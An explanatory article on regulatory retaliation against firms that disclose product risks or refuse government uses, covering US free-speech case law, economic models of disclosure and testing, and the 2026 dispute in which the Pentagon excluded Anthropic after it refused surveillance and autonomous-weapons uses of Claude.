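# Regulatory retaliation against firms that disclose risks or refuse uses

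## What counts as retaliation and how it can be shown

Regulatory retaliation is the use of government power to punish a firm for something it has said or declined to do. It can affect public safety when it targets firms that publish information about severe dangers in their own products, or firms that publicly refuse to let a government use their products in certain ways. Governments learn much of what they know about dangerous products from the companies that make them. A drug maker sees its trial data first, a carmaker is the first to hear from its dealers about a part that keeps failing, and an AI developer can test a model for months before anyone outside has access to it. If a firm is punished for speaking up, it and every other firm that saw the punishment have a reason to withhold bad news. Lawyers call silence caused by fear of such punishment a chilling effect.

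The issue reached American courts in 2026, after the Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) excluded Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, in a dispute over military uses. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found unlawful retaliation. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, denied the company's petitions against a parallel measure, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

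A disclosure is a firm's release, to the public or a regulator, of information about a danger in its own product or field. A refusal is a firm's decision not to supply its product for a particular use, or not to permit that use. The two often occur together, because a firm that turns a government down tends to explain why, and the explanation usually describes a danger. But either can occur alone. For example, a chemical maker may report a toxicity study and keep selling the chemical, or a supplier may decline a contract term without telling anyone else.

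Refusing to sell is also different from defying a legal order. A company can ordinarily choose its customers and its terms, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. A company that ignores a subpoena or a statutory command breaks the law, and the resulting fine is a penalty for disobedience. However, the Defense Production Act gives the US government power to compel supplies it considers essential to national security, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had raised it with Anthropic as an option, as the California court noted. Had he used it, further refusal would have meant defying a legal order.

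Any government step that costs a firm money, access, reputation or legal standing is an adverse action. It is retaliation only if officials took it because of the firm's speech or refusal and would not have taken it otherwise. Officials have a good many such steps to choose from:

- Lost contracts. An agency ends a purchase, or gives the next one to a competitor.
- Exclusion from procurement. An agency bars a supplier from future government work, sometimes through a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that buying from the supplier endangers government systems.
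- Export controls. The government requires a permit before a product or technology may go abroad, then delays or denies the permit.
- Investigations. Demands for documents and testimony cost money and management time even if no charge ever follows.
- Licences. A regulator suspends, withholds or attaches conditions to the permission a firm needs in order to operate.
- Public denunciation. Officials attack a firm by name, and its customers and investors draw their own conclusions.

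A threat to do any of this may be enough, even if officials never carry it out. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, a law review article on informal government pressure, describes how President John F. Kennedy held American steel companies to an agreement on prices in the early 1960s by threatening them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts. The dispute was about inflation rather than speech, but Kennedy threatened the same kinds of action.

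### Three explanations of one event

Retaliation can look identical from outside to ordinary enforcement or a buyer's choice. Suppose a company publishes a finding that its product can cause serious harm, and six weeks later a government agency acts against the company. Officials may have resented the publication and wanted to punish the company. The agency may be a regulator that learned of a hazard it had a duty to look into, and it would have done the same if the facts had come from a hospital or a newspaper. Or the agency may be a customer that read the finding and decided the product no longer suited it. More than one of these explanations may apply in the same case.

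The difference between retaliation and a fair investigation matters more for what a government should change than for whether firms stay silent. Even a company that expects a fair investigation may withhold its findings, as one that fears retaliation would, which is why some regulators promise leniency to firms that report themselves.

Timing, the evidence people cite first, is weaker than it looks because all three explanations predict that an agency will act soon after a disclosure. Timing becomes informative when it does not fit the innocent explanation, for example when the regulator had known of the hazard for years and moved only after the press coverage, or when it opened its inquiry before it had anything to investigate. William Moore, a chief executive who had lobbied against Postal Service policy, made the second argument in the litigation that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision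 in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006). He maintained that postal inspectors had opened a criminal investigation of him well before they had any hint of the schemes for which he later stood trial.

Stated reasons are better evidence, when officials give them. A letter or speech that cites the firm's public statements as the offence is strong evidence of punishment. Reasons that officials write down only after acting deserve less weight, whether or not they suggest retaliation.

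The breadth of a measure is the most useful evidence for distinguishing punishment from a buyer's choice. A customer that has lost confidence in a product stops buying it, but has no purchasing reason to block other people's unrelated dealings with the seller. Similarly, regulators ordinarily limit enforcement to the hazard. If a regulator finds a fault in one of a firm's factories and then suspends permits at all of them, the fault does not explain the suspensions at the others.

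The most telling comparison is with firms that kept silent about the same defect. If a regulator pursues every company with that defect, it is most likely enforcing the rules rather than retaliating. But a regulator may pursue only the firms that disclosed because it doesn't know about the others, so the comparison supports a claim of retaliation when officials knew of the silent firms' violations and did not act. In refusal cases, the equivalent comparison is with a company that declined the same term in private. Usually no such company exists, and courts have to decide how officials would have treated one.

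### The First Amendment test

American courts have a procedure for deciding this. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court treats official punishment for past speech as a violation because it deters people from speaking again. The California court took its test from an earlier appeals court decision. The plaintiff has to show that it engaged in constitutionally protected activity, that the government's action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", and that the protected activity was a substantial motive for the action. If the plaintiff shows all this, the government can still win by proving that it would have acted anyway.

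Public statements about a product's dangers usually count as protected activity, because courts give speech on matters of public concern their strongest protection. It is harder to show that a refusal is protected. In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), the legal blog Dorf on Law doubted that the government was punishing speech, because the dispute was over contract terms. The D.C. Circuit likewise said the company's refusal prompted the measure, in an April 2026 order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The California court found that the company's private and public explanations for its limits were protected speech. In a brief in the same case, FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, and its co-signers went further, arguing that a developer's design choices and usage limits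 are themselves expression. If they are right, even a refusal given without explanation could be protected. Under the California court's narrower reasoning, a firm that explains its refusal has a better claim than one that only declines.

The "ordinary firmness" requirement concerns a hypothetical speaker, so a company can satisfy it while continuing to criticise the government. A ruling in the company's favour on this point is therefore poor evidence that anyone actually stopped speaking.

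The rules on motive come from *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an untenured Ohio teacher. Doyle told a radio station the substance of his principal's memorandum on teachers' dress, and the station broadcast it. About a month later the superintendent recommended against rehiring him and, when Doyle asked why, cited the radio call and an obscene gesture he had made to pupils. The lower courts ordered the school board to take Doyle back because the call had played a substantial part in its decision. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside because it would let a weak teacher make his job safer by doing something controversial just before his contract came up for renewal. The justices wanted speaking out to leave the teacher neither worse nor better off. Once Doyle had shown that the call was a motivating factor,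 they held, the board should have had a chance to prove it more likely than not that it would have declined to rehire him even without the call.

A firm therefore cannot escape an overdue investigation by issuing a press release first. But officials must prove that they *would* have acted anyway, not just that they lawfully *could* have. Lawyers call this standard "but-for" causation, and the U.S. Supreme Court restated it in *Nieves v. Bartlett*, a 2019 decision about an arrest. Officials sometimes meet it despite hostile language. The California court contrasted its own case with *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which another appeals court found that hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points were not enough to prove retaliation, because the executive order had a legitimate security basis and the government would have issued it regardless.

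A claim that criminal charges were retaliatory must meet an extra requirement. Moore's company, Recognition Equipment, made machines that read several lines of an address at once. The Postal Service preferred single-line readers and a nine-digit zip code, and Moore campaigned against that policy in Congress, allegedly after the Postmaster General had asked him to keep quiet. The campaign worked, but the order for multiline machines, worth between $250 million and $400 million, went to a competitor. Postal inspectors then investigated the company twice, and a federal prosecutor charged it and Moore. After six weeks of trial, the judge acquitted them for a "complete lack of direct evidence", and Moore sued the inspectors.

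The Supreme Court's difficulty in *Hartman* was that the person with the grudge was not the person who brought the charges. Prosecutors are immune from such suits, and courts presume that they act properly. The majority therefore required Moore to prove that the prosecutor had lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for the charge. Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that officials could now punish a critic without consequence if they gathered barely enough evidence to charge him. Her objection is especially strong for disclosure, because a firm that reveals its own violation may also supply the probable cause for charging it. The majority also left open whether a retaliatory investigation that never leads to charges violates the Constitution, and for a company the investigation may cause most of the damage.

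### When the government is the customer

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from termination in retaliation for their speech. Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and criticised its commissioners in local newspapers, over landfill fees among other things, until they voted two to one to end his contract. Governments also need some freedom to end contracts, so the Court applied a balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which concerned a teacher dismissed over a public letter about school finances. A judge weighs the speaker's interest in commenting on public matters against the government's interest in working efficiently, and gives some deference to the government's reasonable view of what its work requires.

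Courts defer to the government when it acts as a buyer. If the county had used its sovereign power against Umbehr, for instance by fining him, it would have had to meet the far more demanding test of showing that the measure was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The breadth of a measure can therefore affect which test applies, as well as serving as evidence of retaliation. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, observed that officials could have ended Anthropic's contract and done nothing more. The California court treated the wider exclusion as an exercise of sovereign power and held that it would fail even under *Pickering*.

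Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Umbehr*, thought procurement statutes were better than the Constitution for policing favouritism in contracts. The majority declined to decide whether a bidder with no existing contract can sue. This leaves a sizeable gap, because an agency that wants to punish an outspoken company can wait for the next tender and choose someone else.

### Pressure through third parties

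Officials can also pressure the companies a speaker depends on instead of acting against the speaker directly. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it found objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer visited to check what the distributor had done. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the distributor stopped circulating the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission had violated the publishers' rights.

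The U.S. Supreme Court returned to this point in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had found that insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, broke state law. According to the NRA's complaint, she then told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook similar violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. This is close to a direct comparison with silent firms, since the regulator allegedly knew about the other policies and offered to ignore them. The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had stated a valid claim, but it had to assume that the allegations were true and did not find that Vullo had done these things. A plaintiff must allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action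 meant to punish or suppress speech, and an offer to overlook violations can count as such a threat.

The insurers had admitted violations and agreed to pay fines of $7 million, $1.3 million and $5 million, but this did not defeat the claim against Vullo. Under *Hartman*, by contrast, if a firm's disclosure reveals wrongdoing that gives good grounds for a criminal charge, those grounds will defeat the firm's suit over the prosecution. A regulator who uses equally good grounds as leverage against a critic may still be liable.

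Lakier reads *Vullo* as categorically barring officials from trying to coerce silence, however mild the threat and whether or not it works. Some lower courts had previously looked for threats strong enough to overwhelm the recipient, and she concedes that judges may continue to do so because the opinion did not expressly reject those rulings. She also points out that many episodes never reach a judge, because informal pressure is easy to hide and the businesses subjected to it often have good reasons to comply. Reported cases therefore come disproportionately from plaintiffs willing to fight and officials who left a record, so counting them gives little idea of how often retaliation happens.

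## Economic theory of when firms disclose, stay silent or avoid finding out

Court records leave out the findings that firms never published and the tests they never ran. Economists study these choices with models in which a firm picks the option with the lowest expected cost. The models are much simpler than any real company, but they help explain why a firm that would publish a bad test result if it had one may decide not to run the test.

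### Why silence should count as bad news

Early models optimistically predicted full disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows the quality of its goods and buyers who do not. The seller can reveal as much or as little as it likes, but it cannot lie. Suppose it sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If it announces that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could truthfully have announced at least seven and charged more. If it announces nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore reveals everything, because it never earns more by being vague than by telling the truth.

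The same reasoning applies to hazards. Suppose ten firms each sell a product with a different level of risk, and every firm knows its own level. The firm with the safest product discloses this because buyers would otherwise assume the product carried an average risk. The nine silent firms are now riskier on average, so the safest of them has a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the firm with the most dangerous product has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. Where it works, a disclosure law is unnecessary because buyers can infer that a silent firm sells the most dangerous product.

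Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. His examples were a salesman facing a customer and a regulated firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the interested party discloses everything. In a version where the customer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A regulator with too few staff to read everything a company holds is in much the same position as that customer.

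Unravelling needs several conditions:

- Outsiders know that the firm has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.
- The firm can prove what it discloses. A diamond's weight is easy to check, whereas a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers is not.
- Outsiders notice gaps and assume the worst. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer could, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
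- Disclosure costs nothing, apart from its effect on what outsiders think of the product.

Buyers pay less for a product when its maker discloses a hazard, but they would pay no more than that if the maker stayed silent, because they treat silence as a sign of extreme danger. Retaliation adds a penalty only for firms that disclose, so a firm will disclose only if it gains more from customers' higher opinion of its product than it expects to lose through punishment. Once firms with moderate hazards go quiet, silence becomes a weaker sign of extreme danger, and the makers of the worst products can hide among them.

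### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

Outsiders often don't know whether a firm has any findings to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this uncertainty alone can stop unravelling, because a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, applied the idea to dangerous products. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and consumers cannot see which firms have paid. A firm discloses what it learns if the harm is low and otherwise stays silent, so that consumers cannot distinguish it from firms that never looked.

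A simplified version gives a sense of how much a firm can hide. Suppose that harm is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 and that a share *t* of firms have tested. Firms disclose when their figure is below some level *x*, and outsiders assume that every silent firm has the average harm of the whole silent group. A firm exactly at *x* must do equally well by speaking or staying quiet, so *x* has to equal that average. Solving for it gives:

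*x* = 100 × (1 − √(1 − *t*)) / *t*

If half the firms have tested, *x* is about 59. Outsiders then assume that a silent firm's product does harm of about 59, even if the firm knows the harm is 100. They assume the same of firms that never tested, so they overestimate the average harm from those firms, which is 50. If nine in ten firms have tested, *x* rises to about 76. It reaches 100, and unravelling is complete, only when every firm has tested.

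A firm that has not tested would like to prove that it has no findings, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify this. A government that can use subpoenas and sworn testimony has a better chance of discovering what a firm knows. If testing were free, a case that Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied in 1985, a claim of ignorance would be unconvincing because everyone would expect the firm to have tested. The claim becomes more believable as the cost of the test rises.

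### Why a firm may prefer not to know

The Coors Brewing Company discovered during an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, that spilt beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) recounts the case and notes that the department would never have known of the violations without the company's own work.

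They argue that a firm's tests make it easier for the regulator to penalize violations, because testing leaves documents that an inspector may find and employees who may talk. Suppose a hazard does harm of 100, and the regulator catches it half the time if the firm has tested and a quarter of the time if it has not. With a fine of 200, the tested firm expects to pay 100, which gives it the right incentive to repair the hazard. The untested firm expects to pay only 50, so it will spend at most 50 on finding and repairing a hazard that does twice as much harm. If the repair would cost more than the harm, testing only hurts the firm, since it doubles the expected fine and the firm still won't make the repair.

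Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, had found no such problem. In his model, as Pfaff and Sanchirico explain, testing does not change the chance of a penalty, and a firm that always pays for the harm it causes has good reason to look for hazards. The two results are compatible, because having to pay for harm encourages testing, while a penalty that becomes more likely or heavier because the firm looked discourages it. The law often imposes heavier penalties on those who knew. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that federal environmental prosecutions treat a firm more severely if it knew of a harm and did nothing about it. In 1994 Jennifer Arlen analysed a similar problem in corporate crime, where a company that monitors its employees may uncover offences for which it is liable. Her solution was to make the fine depend on how much monitoring the company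 had done.

Regulators rarely know how hard a firm has looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on signs of effort instead. For example, they propose a smaller fine when the evidence includes the firm's own incriminating documents, because firms that test are more likely to have them. In their illustration, the regulator catches 30% of violations by firms that test and 15% of violations by firms that do not. Documents contribute to 70% of the catches in the first group and 20% in the second. A fine of one and a third times the harm when there are documents, and eight times the harm when there are not, gives both kinds of firm an expected fine equal to the harm. (The article's text gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the arithmetic works only with one and a third.) Testing therefore no longer raises a firm's expected fine, though prosecutors might find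 it strange to go easier on a firm with incriminating files.

A duty to disclose can also discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell compared a rule that makes firms publish whatever they find with one that lets them choose. Testing is worth more to a firm that can withhold a bad result. Firms also have more to lose by not testing when disclosure is voluntary, because consumers suspect that any silent firm is hiding a bad result, whereas under a mandatory rule they take silence to mean the firm doesn't know the risks. More firms therefore test when disclosure is voluntary, and the public may be better informed overall.

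This result supports voluntary disclosure of severe dangers less than it may seem, because the extra information that reaches the public in Polinsky and Shavell's model is good news, and firms still withhold the bad news. Voluntary disclosure helps with dangers mainly if firms fix the problems they find but don't disclose, and the model leaves out repairs made after a test. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when voluntary or mandatory disclosure is better, but they note that mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control how much firms test.

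### What a self-reporting firm should pay

Self-reporting is a firm's voluntary report to a regulator of its own violation or hazard. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, concluded that a firm that self-reports should pay the fine it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. If the regulator catches violators with probability *p* and fines them *s*, that amount is *ps*. For example, with a fine of 100 and a 30% chance of detection, the firm should pay 30. Breaking the rule still costs the firm 30 on average, so the law deters violations as well as before. But the regulator no longer has to search for the firms that come forward, and those firms no longer risk a fine of 100.

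The discount for confessing should be largest when the authorities know least. A firm with a 5% chance of detection should pay 5% of the fine it would face if caught, while one that confesses when investigators have nearly finished should get almost no discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small, which they gave as one reason many violators stay silent. Some violators also underestimate their chance of being caught, or have good reason to think it is lower than average. Others do not realise they have broken a rule, for instance because they do not know that a chemical they use is regulated as toxic.

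Expected retaliation raises the cost of self-reporting. If a firm in the example expects to lose another 10 through retaliation, self-reporting costs it 40, compared with 30 for staying silent. The firm therefore stays silent, and the regulator has to pay for searches that the discount would have made unnecessary.

Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that discounts may also lead a firm to report minor violations to distract the regulator from serious ones. As they describe it, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 policy on self-audits removed the part of a fine based on the violation's gravity if the firm found the problem through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60, among other conditions. But the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, the ones the public has most reason to want reported.

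### A worked example

Suppose that a firm's product has a hazard with probability 0.2. A test that would find it costs 2, and a repair costs 10. An unrepaired hazard eventually costs the firm 30 and society as a whole 200, including the firm's share. The repair is visible to everyone, as with a recall, so a firm that repairs the hazard also discloses it, and disclosure brings a sanction *S*. The firm's expected costs are:

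- With a test: 2 + 0.2 × (10 + *S*) = 4 + 0.2*S*
- Without a test: 0.2 × 30 = 6

The firm tests only when the sanction, *S*, is below 10. Testing cuts society's expected cost from 40 to 4, not counting the sanction, which is a transfer from the firm to the government. A sanction of 11 would therefore deter testing and cost society 36.

Now suppose the only possible sanction is retaliation that would cost the firm 100. If the chance of retaliation is above 10%, the expected sanction is greater than 10 and the firm won't run the test, even if it thinks it will probably escape punishment. If the firm also expects an ordinary penalty of 6, a chance of retaliation above 4% is enough.

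A firm that already has the bad result will disclose it even under a higher sanction. Repairing the hazard and disclosing it costs the firm 10 + *S*, while staying silent and leaving it unrepaired costs 30, so the firm discloses as long as *S* is below 20. With a sanction between 10 and 20, firms would disclose any hazard they knew of but would stop looking for hazards, so an investigator who searched company files for concealed findings would find none.

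Firms have the least incentive to test for rare hazards. In general, the firm tests only if *S* is below 30 − 10 − 2/*h*, where *h* is the probability of the hazard. If *h* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, that limit drops from 10 to zero, and the firm gains nothing by testing even if it expects no sanction. Testing would still cut society's expected cost from 20 to 3.

#### Adding leniency

Leniency makes sense only if silent firms risk a penalty, so suppose the regulator also fines a firm 60 for any unrepaired hazard it discovers. If the regulator discovers half of these hazards, not testing costs the firm 0.2 × (30 + 30) = 12. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a firm that reports itself pays 30, so testing costs 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 10, and the firm tests.

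The rule needs adjusting if ignorance lowers the chance of discovery, as Pfaff and Sanchirico argue it does. Suppose the regulator discovers only a quarter of the hazards at firms that never tested. Not testing then costs 0.2 × (30 + 15) = 9, and the firm skips the test. The regulator can make testing worthwhile by reducing the self-reporter's payment to 15, the expected fine for a firm that never tested, which lowers the cost of testing to 7.

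With that payment of 15, the firm again won't test if the chance of retaliation is above 10%. If the regulator waives the payment, the firm will test at any chance up to 25%. Leniency from one agency can therefore make up for some fear of another, but the regulator can't guarantee that another department won't cancel the firm's contracts. Immunity that is too broad also weakens a firm's reasons to prevent hazards, and Guerrero and Innes found higher toxic pollution under the broadest US state immunity laws.

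#### Making the test compulsory

If the law requires the test, the firm spends 2 whatever it does next. In the version without fines, it then discloses as long as *S* is below 20, so it stays silent only if the chance of retaliation is above 20%, rather than 10%. Past that point, compulsory testing makes matters slightly worse, because the firm pays for the test and hides the result, which leaves society with an expected cost of 42. The law then also needs a penalty for concealment. If retaliation were certain, the expected penalty would have to exceed 80.

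Regulators also have to specify what a firm must test, and they know less than the firm about where the dangers are. Polinsky and Shavell note, for example, that American rules required bicycle makers to test the brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for heavier riders, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

### How punishing one firm affects the others

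Firms estimate the chance of retaliation partly from what happens to other firms. A public punishment, such as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, can therefore change the behaviour of companies the government has never threatened.

Suppose firms think there is a 90% chance that their government is tolerant and retaliates against 2% of disclosures, and a 10% chance that it is vindictive and retaliates against half. The overall chance of retaliation is then 6.8%, which is low enough for the firm in the worked example to test. Now the government punishes one firm for a disclosure. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, the other firms should raise their estimate of the chance that the government is vindictive to about 74%, and of the chance that it would retaliate against them to about 37%. They all stop testing. If there are 20 such firms, society loses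 20 × 36 = 720, while the punished firm lost only 100 from the punishment.

Tolerating disclosures lowers the estimate slowly. If the government had tolerated that first disclosure, the estimate would have fallen only from 6.8% to 4.6%. After one punishment, it takes four tolerated disclosures in a row to bring the estimate back below 10%. And since firms have stopped testing, they have nothing to disclose, so a tolerant government has few chances to show that it is tolerant.

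The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968, in work that Kaplow and Shavell build on, that the authorities can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each more heavily. A government that wanted firms to stay silent could likewise save money by retaliating rarely but severely. If a punishment would cost a firm 1,000, a chance of punishment just above 1% is enough to stop the firm from running the test. Retaliation frightens other firms just as much when a minister only wants to hurt one critic.

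The size of the effect depends on how the other firms explain what they saw. If they believe the agency chose a different supplier, or the punished firm had a private feud with an official, they have less reason to worry. If they see it as ordinary enforcement, they may still revise their estimate of *S*, because fines discourage testing too. A court victory for the punished firm helps by reducing the damage from retaliation, though not necessarily its likelihood. Suppose judges reliably lift such measures within months, so that retaliation costs a firm 40 instead of 100. Firms would then tolerate a chance of retaliation of up to 25%, which is still below the 37% they now expect.

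A firm considering a refusal makes a similar calculation, but it has no test to skip. Suppose that allowing a use would cost it 10, through later liability or the loss of employees, and that declining would lose it a contract worth 6. It declines unless it expects retaliation to cost more than 4. If officials punish only firms that refuse in public, it can still decline in private without giving reasons. The punishment then doesn't reduce what the government can buy, but the public never hears about the danger that led the firm to refuse.

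### What pushes firms to disclose anyway

A good reputation works in the other direction, because it gives a firm future profits to protect. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to go on selling at prices above their costs. In the worked example, if reputation raised the firm's loss on an unrepaired hazard from 30 to 60, the firm would test at any sanction below 40. However, reputation protects the public only if people can eventually trace the harm to the firm, so it does little about harms that appear decades later or have many possible causes.

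Firms also have a reason to disclose risks when customers can use the information to protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a drug may be safer with meals, or a car safer at low speed in snow. A firm that has to compensate injured customers gains by telling them such things, even when the news is bad. Having to take precautions makes customers less keen to buy, but sensible precautions save the firm more in compensation than it loses from lower demand. This incentive does less to offset the threat of retaliation when the government that might retaliate is also the firm's biggest customer.

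Silence is risky because any employee may report a hazard that the firm has hidden. Pfaff and Sanchirico include tips from disgruntled employees among the ways a regulator learns of violations. The risk of a tip encourages a firm to disclose what it already knows, but gives a nervous firm another reason not to test, because the people who run a test become potential witnesses.

The law can punish concealment directly. Polinsky and Shavell cite litigation over failures to disclose in the drug, medical device, car and tobacco industries. Kaplow and Shavell note that under a federal law on hazardous substances, failing to report a release can lead to fines or imprisonment, on top of any penalty for the release itself.

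Such penalties can backfire when firms are free not to test. If the firm in the worked example can repair its product without anyone noticing, testing and repairing quietly costs it 4 on average, whatever the sanction for disclosure. Not testing costs 6, so the firm tests and society avoids the harm from its product, although other makers of the same product learn nothing. This changes if a law against concealment adds an expected penalty of 25 in a country where the firm expects disclosure to bring retaliation costing 20. Testing and repairing quietly then costs 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 25) = 9 on average, and testing and disclosing costs 8, while not testing still costs 6. The firm stops testing, and society's expected cost rises from 4 back to 40.

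Pfaff and Sanchirico propose penalising ignorance too, by adding a fine for any hazard that the firm would have repaired if it had looked. In this example, an expected additional fine of more than 10 for each such hazard would make testing and disclosure the cheapest choice again, despite the retaliation. The regulator would not need to know whether the firm had tested, but it would need a good estimate of repair costs to tell which hazards the firm would have fixed.

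## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

How much a public punishment frightens other firms depends partly on why they think it was imposed. In 2026, two federal courts considered much the same events in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and reached different conclusions about why officials had acted. In August, a judge in California found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them. In September, two of three appeals judges in Washington found that officials had acted because the company refused a contract term.

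### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), largely from undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

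The Pentagon's users had to follow a looser usage policy than ordinary customers did. By January 2026 it allowed them to do things such as analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which, as the D.C. Circuit described it, Claude could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself. These limits were contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

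The limits did not worry officials at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect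 more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it preferred another supplier.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the clause general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This partly supports the government's account. Officials wanted the same term from every AI supplier and had asked Anthropic for it before newspapers reported the dispute, so the demand itself was not a reaction to bad publicity. But the memorandum does not explain how officials treated Anthropic after it refused.

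Also in January, Amodei published an essay on the risks of AI, calling for "bright red lines" against its use for surveillance and repression in democracies. The press reported on the contract dispute in January and February, and Amodei gave the New York Times an interview about it. The essay takes up 88 pages of the administrative record, the file that the government certified to the court as the basis for its actions. This suggests that officials had the company's advocacy in mind, but it is weak proof of motive because the file also contains statements that Michael wrote later for the litigation.

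A military operation overseas added to the tension. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in it while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use, and Michael cited nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

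On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

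Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely.

President Trump responded the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, gave departments that depended on them up to six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" and directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies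 began complying the same day, including some with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws on March 3. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws with different wording

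Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 after concluding in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies too. The two laws share much of their wording, but their differences decided a large part of the litigation.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
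|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product |
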